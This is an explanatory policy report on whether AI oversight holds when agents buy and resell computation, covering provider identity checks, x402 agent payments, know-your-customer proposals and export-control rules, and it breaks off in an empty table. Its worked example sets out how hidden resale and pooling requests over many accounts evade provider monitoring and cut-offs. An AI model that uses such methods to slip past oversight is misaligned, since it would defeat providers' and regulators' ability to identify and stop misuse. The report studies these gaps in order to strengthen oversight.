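# Can safety guarantees hold when AI agents buy and resell computation from each other?

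## What does oversight of AI computing rest on, and what does resale change?

AI models run on specialised processors, housed by the tens of thousands in data centres. Few of the people and firms that use AI own these processors. Most buy computation from a company that does, in one of two forms.

One form is compute, where the buyer rents processors for a time and runs its own software on them, perhaps to train a new model or run an existing one. The sellers, known as compute providers, include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that even AI developers often rent at scale because data centres cost so much up front, though some of the largest run their own or have an exclusive partnership with a compute provider.

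The other form is model access. A model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs a model and sells its answers. The buyer's software sends requests and receives answers through a channel called an API, and the buyer pays by the amount of text. Buyers can also go through cloud and hosting platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock (the AWS service that offers models from many developers), or routers, such as OpenRouter, which put many sellers behind one interface (*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, 2026). A router may own neither the model nor the processors. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, reports that the number of companies running models for others has grown quickly.

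Sellers of computation are well placed to oversee AI because they already keep customer records, measure use and can cut off access. Heim and colleagues built on this by proposing that compute providers keep records, verify customers and enforce rules. But these controls apply to the customer, who may not be the one using the computation. The customer may be a reseller, or it may be an AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps with little human input. An agent that can buy computation can in principle resell it.

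### Five guarantees

A safety guarantee here means a claim about safety that holds under stated conditions. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power make such claims in "safety cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Traditional safety cases rely on well-specified system boundaries, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that an AI system's risks shift with the context of its deployment, which resale changes even when the model stays the same.

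A provider's claim that it can cut off anyone who misuses its model holds if each account belongs to one user and a user who loses an account cannot get another. If either condition fails, the claim is false, even though the provider's software works as before.

Five such claims matter when computation changes hands:

- Identification: someone knows who the end user is, meaning the last buyer, the one who puts the computation to use.
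- Observation: someone sees enough of the use to judge it.
- Intervention: someone can stop the supply, and it stays stopped.
- Integrity: the model that answers, and the safeguards around it, are the ones the seller claims.
- Responsibility: someone answers for harm.

A provider can have some of the information that oversight needs and lack the rest. A compute provider may have a customer's full registration papers and know how many processors the customer is using, but be unable to see the code or data on them. A model provider may read every request without knowing who wrote it.

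### How they work in a direct sale

Suppose a firm opens an account with a model provider and uses the answers in its own business.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that responsible use of powerful technology "starts with knowing who is using it". An individual shows a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar checks and says that one person can verify only one account or organisation. Neither company checks everybody. Anthropic asks for verification in "a few use cases". OpenAI asks for it before giving access to certain products or models, and a customer who fails keeps the access it already had. So identification is strong for part of the market, but for much of the rest it amounts to an email address and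 a means of payment.

A provider can observe how its models are used with little extra effort, since every request passes through its machines. OpenAI introduced checks with GPT-5 that sort requests by risk, and it can hold back an answer while it runs further tests. Observation is harder when the customer is a business with its own users, such as a tutoring app with thousands of pupils, because OpenAI sees only one account. To tell the pupils apart, OpenAI asks the app to attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable label, such as a scrambled version of the pupil's email address. These labels are "recommended but not required", and only the app can match one to a person.

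If an organisation's requests repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single safety identifier, but it tells developers that this works only if they keep the blocked person from opening a new account. Even before any resale, then, OpenAI's intervention depends on the customer to keep a blocked person from returning.

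Integrity rests on the provider's word, backed by contract. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI warrants that the service will conform in all material respects to its documentation. The buyer cannot inspect the computation, but only one company is responsible for it. Integrity is less certain for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured live services for six open models and found that the same model varied sharply in quality between sellers, and that price did not reliably predict the difference. One seller's version was nearly normal on knowledge questions but drastically worse on multi-step reasoning, which can happen without anyone cheating.

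The customer takes on most of the responsibility. Under the same agreement, OpenAI's customer is liable for everything that happens under its account, including what its own users do, and must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the rules. The customer may not resell or lease its account, or buy and sell API keys (the secret codes that give software access to an account). The version that the US General Services Administration approved in April 2026 for government buyers keeps the ban on reselling accounts. Anthropic's commercial terms, as recorded by the monitoring site ConductAtlas, forbid resale "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". The other guarantees depend on these bans, which let a provider treat one account as one customer.

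### One resale chain, worked through

Now lengthen the chain. A small design firm has an agent that drafts documents and buys model access when it needs some. The firm is the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. The agent finds a cheap offer from a second agent, whose whole business is selling access. That second agent holds forty accounts with one model provider, twenty from each of two resellers. The resellers opened the accounts in their own staff's names, sold the API keys and kept the administrator logins. The selling agent has 300 buyers and spreads their requests evenly over the forty accounts, a practice known as pooling. (The numbers are invented.)

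| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The design firm | Its agent's instructions, bills and results | Its agent's budget |
| The firm's agent | Its own requests and answers; the seller's price and payment address | Its own purchases |
| The pooling agent | The text of all 300 buyers' requests and answers; a payment address for each, probably no name | Service to any one buyer |
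| Each reseller | Who paid for its twenty accounts; their usage totals | Its own twenty accounts |
| The model provider | The text of every request that reaches it, under forty accounts in the names of the resellers' staff | Any account, or any single answer |

After resale, the model provider still reads each request it serves and can refuse one that is plainly dangerous, but it can no longer tell which requests come from the same buyer. A buyer who sends 200 requests in a day appears as five requests on each of forty accounts, mixed with requests from 299 other buyers. If the harm is visible only across many requests, each account holds a fortieth of the evidence.

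Account-level penalties work poorly against this kind of pooling. When one buyer in the pool misbehaves, the warning signs are spread over all forty accounts. Either every account stays under the threshold and nothing happens, or many cross it and the provider shuts off innocent buyers along with the guilty one. Even after a shutoff, the pooling agent can get forty more accounts from the resellers. Only the pooling agent can cut off the guilty buyer alone, but it earns money on each request and has no agreement with the provider.

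To identify that buyer, an investigator has to link records from the provider, a reseller and the pooling agent, and then find the owner of the buying agent. If any one of those records is missing, the investigator can't trace the buyer.

Resale also creates risks for the design firm. It paid for a particular model, but the pooling agent could send the request to a cheaper one. The incentive to do so is large, since Demirer and colleagues found open models selling for 90% less than closed models of comparable intelligence. The pooling agent can also keep copies of the firm's documents. The resellers are formally answerable to the provider for whatever happens on their accounts, but the firm has no contract with them and may not know they exist.

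### Disclosed and hidden resale

Resale damages oversight when it is hidden, not when the chain is long. In disclosed resale, the model provider knows about the reseller and has agreed with it on who does what. In hidden resale, the reseller poses as the end user, as grey-market sellers of model access do. Hidden resale breaks the provider's terms, and whether it also breaks the law depends on the country and the use.

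Amazon Bedrock shows how disclosed resale can move a guarantee from one company to another. In June 2026, buyers of Anthropic's newest models on Bedrock had to agree that Anthropic would receive their prompts and answers, keep them for 30 days and have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The analyst firm Securosis objected that regulated companies and European organisations had chosen Bedrock because model providers never saw their data. AWS has since taken over this role for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. It keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them, and Anthropic receives none of them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Customers who do not consent cannot use those models unless AWS and Anthropic grant an exemption. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* policy, AWS may also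 suspend customers who break the rules or ignore its questions. Anthropic's guarantee that use of these models is monitored therefore depends on how well AWS does the monitoring.

Microsoft's Foundry service splits the work the other way. Microsoft knows the customers, who log in and track their usage through it, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* confirms that Anthropic handles the prompts for the version on Microsoft's own infrastructure.

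Routers have looser control. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* require customers to accept each model provider's terms and make their own customers accept them too, so a disclosed chain can have several layers. Customers may not resell API access or open several accounts to get around limits, and OpenRouter may cut off a customer when a model provider asks. OpenRouter tries to pass on the country a request came from, but warns that it cannot always do so accurately. When a model provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a scrambled one. If the customer has not labelled its users, they all share a single identity, and one user can trigger a block on the whole account. The pooling problem therefore also arises in an open business, but here the model provider knows which company to contact, and that company has a contract and a customer record.

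Lawful resale also has benefits. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through one standard interface, chooses among sellers of the same model by price or speed, and lets developers name a substitute in case their first choice fails. A study by He and colleagues shows that a router that measures quality can save its customers money and steer them away from degraded services. Cloud resale lets a company use the access controls it already has, and can keep its data from the model's maker. Banning all resale to stop hidden resale would eliminate these benefits.

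### What agents might add

People have resold computation secretly without agents, and an ordinary script can spread requests over forty accounts. Agents might change the speed of resale and the number of sellers. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight" and to pay one another for resources as they work. They conclude that guardrails must be in place beforehand, since a person will often be unable to step in at the time. OpenAI usually allows seven days between a warning and a cut-off. That suits a customer who will still be there a week later, but a selling agent could appear, serve a few hundred buyers and disappear in an afternoon.

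Identity checks are also hard to justify for small purchases. A passport check is reasonable for an account that will spend thousands of dollars, but far too much to ask for a purchase worth a few cents. An agent could also split a large job among many sellers, none of whom would see enough of it to be suspicious.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when there are many short-lived sellers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "problem of many hands" and allows that centralised oversight of large agent networks may not be possible. This is a forecast about a future network. Agents won't necessarily make oversight harder, because software can attach a credential to every purchase and log every sale, tasks that a human reseller would skip.

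Finally, resale can change who approves a seller. OpenRouter requires a user to be at least 18 years old and, when acting for a company, to have the authority to bind it. Those conditions are written for a person who reads and accepts the terms. An agent with a budget can choose a seller that nobody at the company has heard of, and the company may not find out until it gets the bill.

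## Are AI agents already buying and reselling computation?

An agent can already pay for a model's answer without opening an account or having a person approve the purchase. The most widely used method is x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a standard reply code from web servers. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) traces the code to 1997, when the designers of the web's HTTP standard reserved it for future use. It then went unused for more than two decades because no payment system could move very small sums cheaply enough.

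### Paying without an account

Suppose the design firm's agent from the last section wants one answer from a model, at a price of two cents. The firm has put money into the agent's wallet, which is software that holds digital currency and signs payments. The currency is a stablecoin, meaning one pegged to an ordinary currency, and in practice it is nearly always the dollar-pegged USDC. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, sets out the sequence:

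1. Request: the agent sends its question to the seller's web address.
2. Price: the seller's server replies with code 402 and the terms, which include the price and the address to pay.
3. Signature: the agent's wallet signs an authorisation for two cents, and the agent sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
4. Settlement: an intermediary called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits the payment to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The facilitator also pays the ledger's transaction fee, known as gas.
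5. Delivery: the seller sends the answer.

*When Machines Pay Machines* describes a second version of x402 that adds sessions tied to a wallet for heavy uses such as model access. With a session, an agent that calls a model thousands of times a day doesn't have to repeat the whole process for each call.

The seller learns which address paid but not who owns it. Anyone can see both addresses and the amount on the ledger, but Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that nothing on it shows who controls a payment. The ledger also doesn't show what the money bought, because the request and the answer are sent outside it. A buyer refused at one address may soon return with another. Sellers can add their own checks, but x402 itself doesn't identify buyers or give sellers a lasting way to block them.

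A newer competitor, the Machine Payments Protocol, came out in mid-March 2026. The payments company Stripe and the blockchain firm Tempo built it with contributions from Visa, and Hodge describes it as a way for machines to pay each other for services such as APIs and model answers. Of the emerging standards Hodge compares, x402 is the only one whose full payment volume is public, so most of the evidence about agents' spending concerns x402.

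### Buying in the owner's name

Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and software, announced in April that agents could open hosting accounts for their owners through a service called Stripe Projects. Stripe also helped design a scheme that ties each purchase to a known customer.

The owner first signs in to Stripe. The agent then reads a catalogue of services and picks what it needs. Stripe confirms the owner's identity to Cloudflare, which opens an account for the owner and returns an API token that lets the agent use it. Stripe also supplies a payment token, which lets Cloudflare bill the owner without the agent seeing a card number. A human has to accept Cloudflare's terms, but the agent can do everything else, from opening the account to putting a finished application online. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

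Unlike an x402 seller, Cloudflare has a customer it can bill, contact and suspend, but how well it knows that customer depends on Stripe. Cloudflare's announcement describes matching people by the email address they use with Stripe and mentions no check of identity documents. Cloudflare also invites any platform with signed-in users to take Stripe's role, and some of those platforms may have much looser sign-up rules. The spending cap applies to each provider separately, so an agent that buys from ten providers can spend $1,000 a month before anyone has to raise a limit.

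### What the payment counts measure

The largest claims about agents' spending come from *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*, a report published in October 2026 by Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency payments. According to Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. The total in mid-2025 was about 1,500, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. The median time developers took to go from a wallet's first deposit to its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

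FintecDaily's summary of the report calls model answers the largest single category of spending, but neither it nor Grigera Naón gives their share of the total. FintecDaily's figure of 88.1% is the portion of payments for model answers that came from American wallets, not the share of spending that went to model answers. The only firm limit on what agents spent on model access through x402 is total x402 spending on all blockchains, which FintecDaily puts at a little over $50 million.

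They almost certainly spent far less, because many of these payments were not purchases. The facilitator pays the gas, so anyone can move money between their own wallets millions of times at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues calculate that reproducing all 136.7 million of the payments they studied would cost about $355,583 in gas, which the facilitators would pay. People also have motives to do this. For example, FintecDaily reports that in x402's early months, speculators had to pay through the protocol to get a novelty cryptocurrency called PING.

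TRM Labs, the blockchain analysis company that published Hodge's study, tried to filter out such payments. Hodge began with all 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million, that known facilitators had settled on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. About half of the money, $25.62 million, remained.

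Some of the remaining payers were agents and others were ordinary scripts, such as a program that buys the same weather report every hour. Agents and scripts leave identical records, so Hodge set a permissive test and a strict one. A payer passed the permissive test if its payments averaged less than a dollar, varied in amount and went through a facilitator. To pass the strict test, it also had to keep this up for months, and either appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the $25.62 million (about $1.9 million) by the permissive test and 0.6% (about $154,000) by the strict one. The strict figure averages just under $10,000 a month over the sixteen months, in line with Hodge's own estimate that agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

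These tests work poorly for some buyers of computation. Hodge assumes that an agent explores several services while a script keeps paying one price, and acknowledges that this may miss agents built for a single purpose. An agent that bought all its answers from one router would fail the strict test unless it had registered. It would also fail the permissive test if the router charged a fixed price per answer. An agent that rented processors for several dollars an hour would fail the permissive test too, because its payments would average more than a dollar. But a simple script that paid for model access by the amount of text would pass the permissive test, because its payments would vary with the length of the answers. The 7.5% is therefore a rough guide, not an upper limit.

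Ling and colleagues tried to find out how much of the money reached anyone independent of the payer, without determining who was an agent. They studied 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They traced the source of each wallet's funds and grouped wallets that shared an unusual funder or had suspiciously similar addresses. Then they checked whether the money left the group.

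| Group | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or all the money circulates in a closed group | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and seller belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The payment reaches someone outside any group that includes the payer | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

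Three wallets made nearly all of the self-payments. They paid themselves about 27 million times in a campaign that ended in November 2025, when all three stopped within the same two seconds.

The internal payments are harder to judge. In one case, an operator called lnpay gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own address and none to an outside seller, and 98.34% of the money went back to the original funder. It looks as if the wallets were set up just to generate payments. But Ling and colleagues don't call the payments fake, because an honest company that held wallets for thousands of customers would also fund them from one account, and its customers would look like a linked group on the ledger.

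Their range for independent trade is wide because of this uncertainty. The upper end, $20.3 million, includes all payments they could not prove fictitious, both internal and unattributed. The lower end, $187,861, includes only unattributed money that reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 sellers. The remaining unattributed money, roughly $12.6 million, went to unidentified addresses. Some may belong to private services with real customers, and others may be ordinary wallets. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two wallets with no visible link can have the same owner.

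The catalogue gives some reason to favour the lower part of the range. Its 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 payment addresses, of which only 249 had ever earned $10 or more. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, only 474 still replied with a request for payment. They also trained a model to spot payers that behaved like manufactured traffic, and it flagged 87.82% of the payers in the unattributed group. That result deserves less weight because, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge, real agents also make small, regular, automated payments. Neither end of the range counts only agents or only computation, so a person's script that bought stock prices would count as independent trade.

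Hodge and Ling's team each excluded roughly half of the money. Because they used different methods and covered different periods, it is fairly safe to say that about half of x402's headline value is not ordinary commerce. Hodge's three screens may be too lenient, since an operator with 337 apparent buyers would pass them all, so part of the $25.62 million is probably circular too.

The same problem affects the Chainalysis count. Its total of 138.5 million by the end of September 2026 is barely more than the 136.7 million that Ling and colleagues found on the same blockchain by June. If Chainalysis counted the same payments, more than 80% of its total was money moving within a single wallet or a linked group. The 18-minute gap between first deposit and first payment doesn't prove that agents are busy either, because circular schemes are also quick. One operator that Ling and colleagues studied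 got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer.

Other figures differ just as widely. Visa reports about $15.0 million in adjusted volume since the launch. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* notes that, for a single 30-day period, Bloomberg reported $24 million using figures from x402's own website, while the data firm Allium found about $3 million. Growth has also been uneven. Daily payments fell from about 731,000 in December 2025 to about 57,000 in February 2026, according to Artemis data published by BeInCrypto. Ling and colleagues attribute the largest swings mainly to operators switching their own campaigns on and off. Chainalysis's head of research, Eric Jardine, told Grigera Naón that the trend was likely to be exponential, but a cumulative total cannot fall even when daily activity does.

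TRM Labs and Chainalysis both benefit commercially if banks and exchanges believe that agents make huge numbers of payments that need monitoring. TRM sells monitoring, and Hodge ends by calling for monitoring "built for volume rather than value". Chainalysis advertises real-time transaction monitoring on the same site as research such as *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026). Hodge's low estimate of agents' spending is more believable because it runs against this commercial interest.

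### Purchases that leave no public record

A company that wants its agent to rent processors doesn't need a cryptocurrency wallet. It probably already has a cloud account and can give the agent a credential for it. Stripe Projects supports this directly. An owner who is already a Cloudflare customer can grant access, and the agent then sets up services on the existing account. The charge appears on the owner's ordinary bill and not on a blockchain, and neither Hodge's figures nor Ling's include it.

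Agents buying computation for their users could easily be the larger market, but nobody has published a measurement of it. Cloudflare writes that agents "increasingly" handle accounts, payments and credentials for their users, but doesn't say how many do. A compute provider might not know either, since an order from an agent with the owner's credential can look the same as an order from the owner. For oversight, such purchases are close to a direct sale, because the provider can still identify the customer and cut them off, even if no person chose the particular purchase.

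The two kinds of purchase are also becoming harder to distinguish. FintecDaily reports that in May 2026 AWS launched AgentCore Payments, which lets an agent running on Amazon's cloud pay other services through x402 from a wallet its developer has funded. An agent can therefore run on its owner's well-documented cloud account and buy model answers from a seller that knows only its payment address.

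Some networks sell computation for their own digital tokens. Bittensor's tokens pay for model answers, and Render's pay for processor time. Cambridge Judge Business School lists their market values as $3.4 billion and $900 million. Those values reflect what investors think the tokens are worth. They don't measure how much computation anyone has bought or distinguish agents from human customers.

### Signs of resale

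The closest thing to resale over x402 is StableEnrich. The company Merit Systems built it to combine data from suppliers such as Google Maps and Whitepages, according to a16z crypto. It shows that a middleman can buy from conventional suppliers and sell to agents by the query. But a company rather than an AI agent designed and runs it, and it sells data rather than computation.

Hodge found another kind of middleman, an "agent-payment router." Payments for AI services picked up again in mid-2026, after months in which a single payment contract had dominated x402, and they now flowed through this router instead of one storefront. Hodge does not say whether the router resells model access or only passes payments along to the sellers.

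People resell model access for cryptocurrency. Chainalysis describes a shadow market that uses cryptocurrency, among other tools, to help Chinese AI companies get around American export controls. The sellers in that market are proxy services, not AI agents trading on their own initiative.

Ling and colleagues looked for signs of longer chains in the payments. If agents resold to one another, money should often pass from A to B and then to C. They found almost none of the structure they expected from such a market. Payments ran from groups of wallets to central addresses, and those addresses shared hardly any customers. Among the 40 busiest, the typical pair had no payers in common, which also suggests that few agents shopped around between large sellers.

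Their evidence on chains is weaker than it first appears. One of their main measures detects a core of addresses in which every member can reach every other by following payments. A simple chain of sales would not create such a core, because the money moves in only one direction. They also report that 20.40% of payments ended at addresses that never paid anyone through x402. The rest went to addresses that did pay someone. Much of that was the circular traffic described above, but some could have been resale.

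A more basic limit of any study of this kind is that the ledger may record only one side of a resale. A reseller could collect two cents from each buyer through x402 and pay its own supplier by card at the end of the month, so the ledger would show its income but not its purchases. An agent reselling model access today would probably do it this way, because many model providers bill conventional accounts.

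Agents do buy computation, but the x402 part of that trade is tiny. By Hodge's tests, agents spent between $154,000 and $1.9 million through x402 in sixteen months, on services of every kind. Nobody has yet documented an agent that resells computation on its own initiative. Technical barriers don't explain this, since an x402 seller needs only a web address, a wallet and something to sell. For now, evidence on how well rules and safeguards work when computation is resold has to come from human resellers.

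## How far down a resale chain do know-your-customer rules reach?

Banks have long had to identify and verify customers before serving them, a duty known as know-your-customer (KYC). Since 2023, researchers and US officials have tried to extend it to companies that rent out processors. They were worried about dangerous new models and Chinese access to American chips. They gave little thought to agents but still ran into the resale problem.

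### The case for checks at compute providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes what know-your-customer checks might involve. A compute provider would ask a company for proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately control it or own at least a quarter of it, and check all this against government registers. The company would explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for. Where relevant, the provider would also look into "sublessors", the parties in a chain of subletting.

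The checks would continue after the sale. If a customer said it was running a finished model but its usage looked like training, the provider would ask questions. The provider would also keep records of who received or was refused very large amounts of compute, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile to the government. Warning signs would include appearing on a sanctions list, unexplained funding and large data flows to a country of concern. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the service.

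Heim and colleagues developed this into a wider role for compute providers a year later. They argue that, without reading the customer's code, a provider can probably tell how much compute a job has used and whether it is training a model or running one. It can't tell what data went into the training unless the customer gives it access. They compare compute providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding. The comparison fails when access is resold. An airline checks the passenger at the gate, so a stranger can't use a resold ticket, but a compute provider checks whoever opened the account, and anyone with the login can use it.

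Compute providers are a convenient place for checks because few of them can supply the thousands of closely connected processors that a frontier training run needs. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and note that a customer spending tens of millions usually has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider already knows a good deal about the buyer, if only to make sure it gets paid. Providers can also switch off rented processors, whereas nobody can recall a chip after shipping it abroad.

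This argument assumes a large customer. An agent that rents one processor for an hour never talks to a sales team, and Egan and Heim would apply their full checks only above a very high threshold of computation. Both papers also focus on compute, and Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. So if a reseller rents processors, loads an open-weight model and sells the answers, the provider would check the reseller, but nobody would have to check the buyers.

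Egan and Heim recognize that customers may not admit to reselling, and suggest that the government might search the dark web for signs of undisclosed resale of large amounts of compute. KYC can work well on resellers that declare themselves, but finding undeclared ones requires an investigation.

### The American proposal of January 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make some of this legally binding. The rule combined two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks on foreign users of American cloud services, to combat hacking. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also called for reports on foreign customers who trained powerful models. Several of the proposed rule's clauses dealt directly with resale.

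| Clause | What it would have required | Effect on a resale chain |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a provider | The rule covered any US person offering "infrastructure as a service": processing, storage or networks on which customers run software of their own choosing | A US reseller would have had the same duties as the owner of the data centre; a seller of ready-made model answers probably would not |
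| Customer identification programme | Providers would have a written procedure for finding out which customers were foreign and verifying who they were, using details such as name, address, source of payment and internet address | Even small accounts and free trials would have needed checks |
| Beneficial owners | Providers would also identify the people who controlled a foreign customer or owned at least 25% of it | A shell company could not hide its owners, but its buyers could stay unknown |
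| Foreign resellers | US providers could deal only with foreign resellers that ran an equivalent identification programme | The checks would have reached at least one step further down the chain |
| Large training runs | Providers would report when they learned that a foreign person was training a large model that could help with malicious hacking; resellers would report to their providers | The government would have relied on the reseller to notice the run and pass the news up |

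The Commerce Department can't easily inspect a small cloud company in Malaysia, but it can punish the American company that supplies it. The foreign-reseller clause was a clever use of that power. It would have required American companies to make sure their foreign resellers checked customers, and to stop supplying any reseller that didn't.

The clause was less clear about longer chains. If the Malaysian reseller sold to a Vietnamese company that then sold to someone else, the Malaysian reseller would have identified the Vietnamese company and its owners. But the proposal did not clearly require anyone to make the Vietnamese company check its own buyers. The department could have fixed this by requiring each reseller to impose the same duty on the next, much as OpenRouter makes its customers pass on the model providers' terms.

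The proposal also did not require the same verification of American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record-keeping to domestic customers who used frontier-scale compute, since dangerous models could also come from inside the United States. An American who rented processors and secretly resold them would have broken the rule, because a US reseller counted as a provider. But the cloud company would have had little reason to look closely at that account.

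The Commerce Department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but left in place Trump's 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks. A gap in reporting remained in June 2026, when two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said that companies needed "legal clarity" to do so, which suggests that the 2024 proposal had not put them under a general duty to report.

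### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but for years they did not stop those companies from renting the chips in another country. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS decided that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and it took the same view in 2014.

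The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that rental would increase China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026, if reports are right that Chinese companies could remotely use the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate version, S. 3519, covers fewer services. The difference comes down to how much of the work the cloud company does:

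- Infrastructure: the customer rents processors and supplies the software. Both versions cover this.
- Platform: the cloud company also supplies and manages the tools for building or training a model. The Senate version leaves this out.
- Software: the customer uses a finished product, such as a model that answers requests. The House version appears to cover this, and the Senate version does not.

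IAPS argues that the Senate text is too narrow, because a company barred from renting processors could train the same model on a managed platform. It wants the Senate to add platforms, including managed services for training and running AI models. It is more cautious about adding software, because a broad definition could give the government sweeping power over ordinary online services.

A reseller could also exploit the Senate's definition by renting processors as infrastructure and offering them to its own customers as a platform, which the bill doesn't cover. The Senate's definition of a "foreign person of concern" covers entities located or headquartered in countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and people subject to their jurisdiction. It may not cover a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

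Including software would bring model access under export control. The government has already tried to do this without the bill. IAPS describes a letter from the Commerce Secretary telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter left it unclear whether answering a foreigner's request over the internet counted as exporting the model. Anthropic shut off access, presumably because it thought this might count.

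Both versions of the bill concern what BIS may control. Neither creates a KYC scheme, so BIS would still have to write rules about who checks whom. The Senate version was in committee when IAPS proposed its changes. In November 2026, BIS used its existing power over the chips to restrict remote access.

### The rule now in force

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Anyone exporting or transferring an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to supply a lot of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule doesn't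 treat renting computing power as an export.

A data centre supplies "a lot" when it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that BIS uses to compare chips, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total can cover several data centres if they are linked and share work as one system. The law firm expects the threshold and the method of calculating the total to be important topics in companies' comments on the rule.

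The rule reaches further down a chain than older export controls in two ways. It covers "direct or indirect access", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so it still applies when there is a reseller between the data centre and a Chinese company. It also covers later changes of use. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and then starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

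The 2024 proposal would have required resellers to check their own customers. The 2026 rule leaves most of that work to companies that own, operate or ship the chips. They must investigate their customers, including any Chinese ownership or control. A reseller that rents processors without possessing them seems to have no separate licensing duty, but the data centre may refuse to serve it unless it reveals its buyers.

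Much then depends on what the data centre knows. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, and a company that deliberately ignores the signs still counts as knowing. But a data centre that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies may not have known. The licence duty also seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, because renting out chips that never leave the country involves no export. The Remote Access Security Act could still affect those data centres.

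The rule is also much narrower than a general identity check. An operator has to find out whether a customer has a Chinese parent company, but not whether a customer in Ohio or Denmark plans to build a weapon or run a scam.

### Three chains across borders

Journalists have reported several cases in which Chinese companies used restricted chips through companies in other countries. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced a shipment of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips to Jakarta. A month later, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent was using Blackwell chips in Osaka. American authorities suspect that the law was broken in a third case, which involves the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed.

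| Case | Owner and operator | Reseller or other intermediary | End user | Legal position when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
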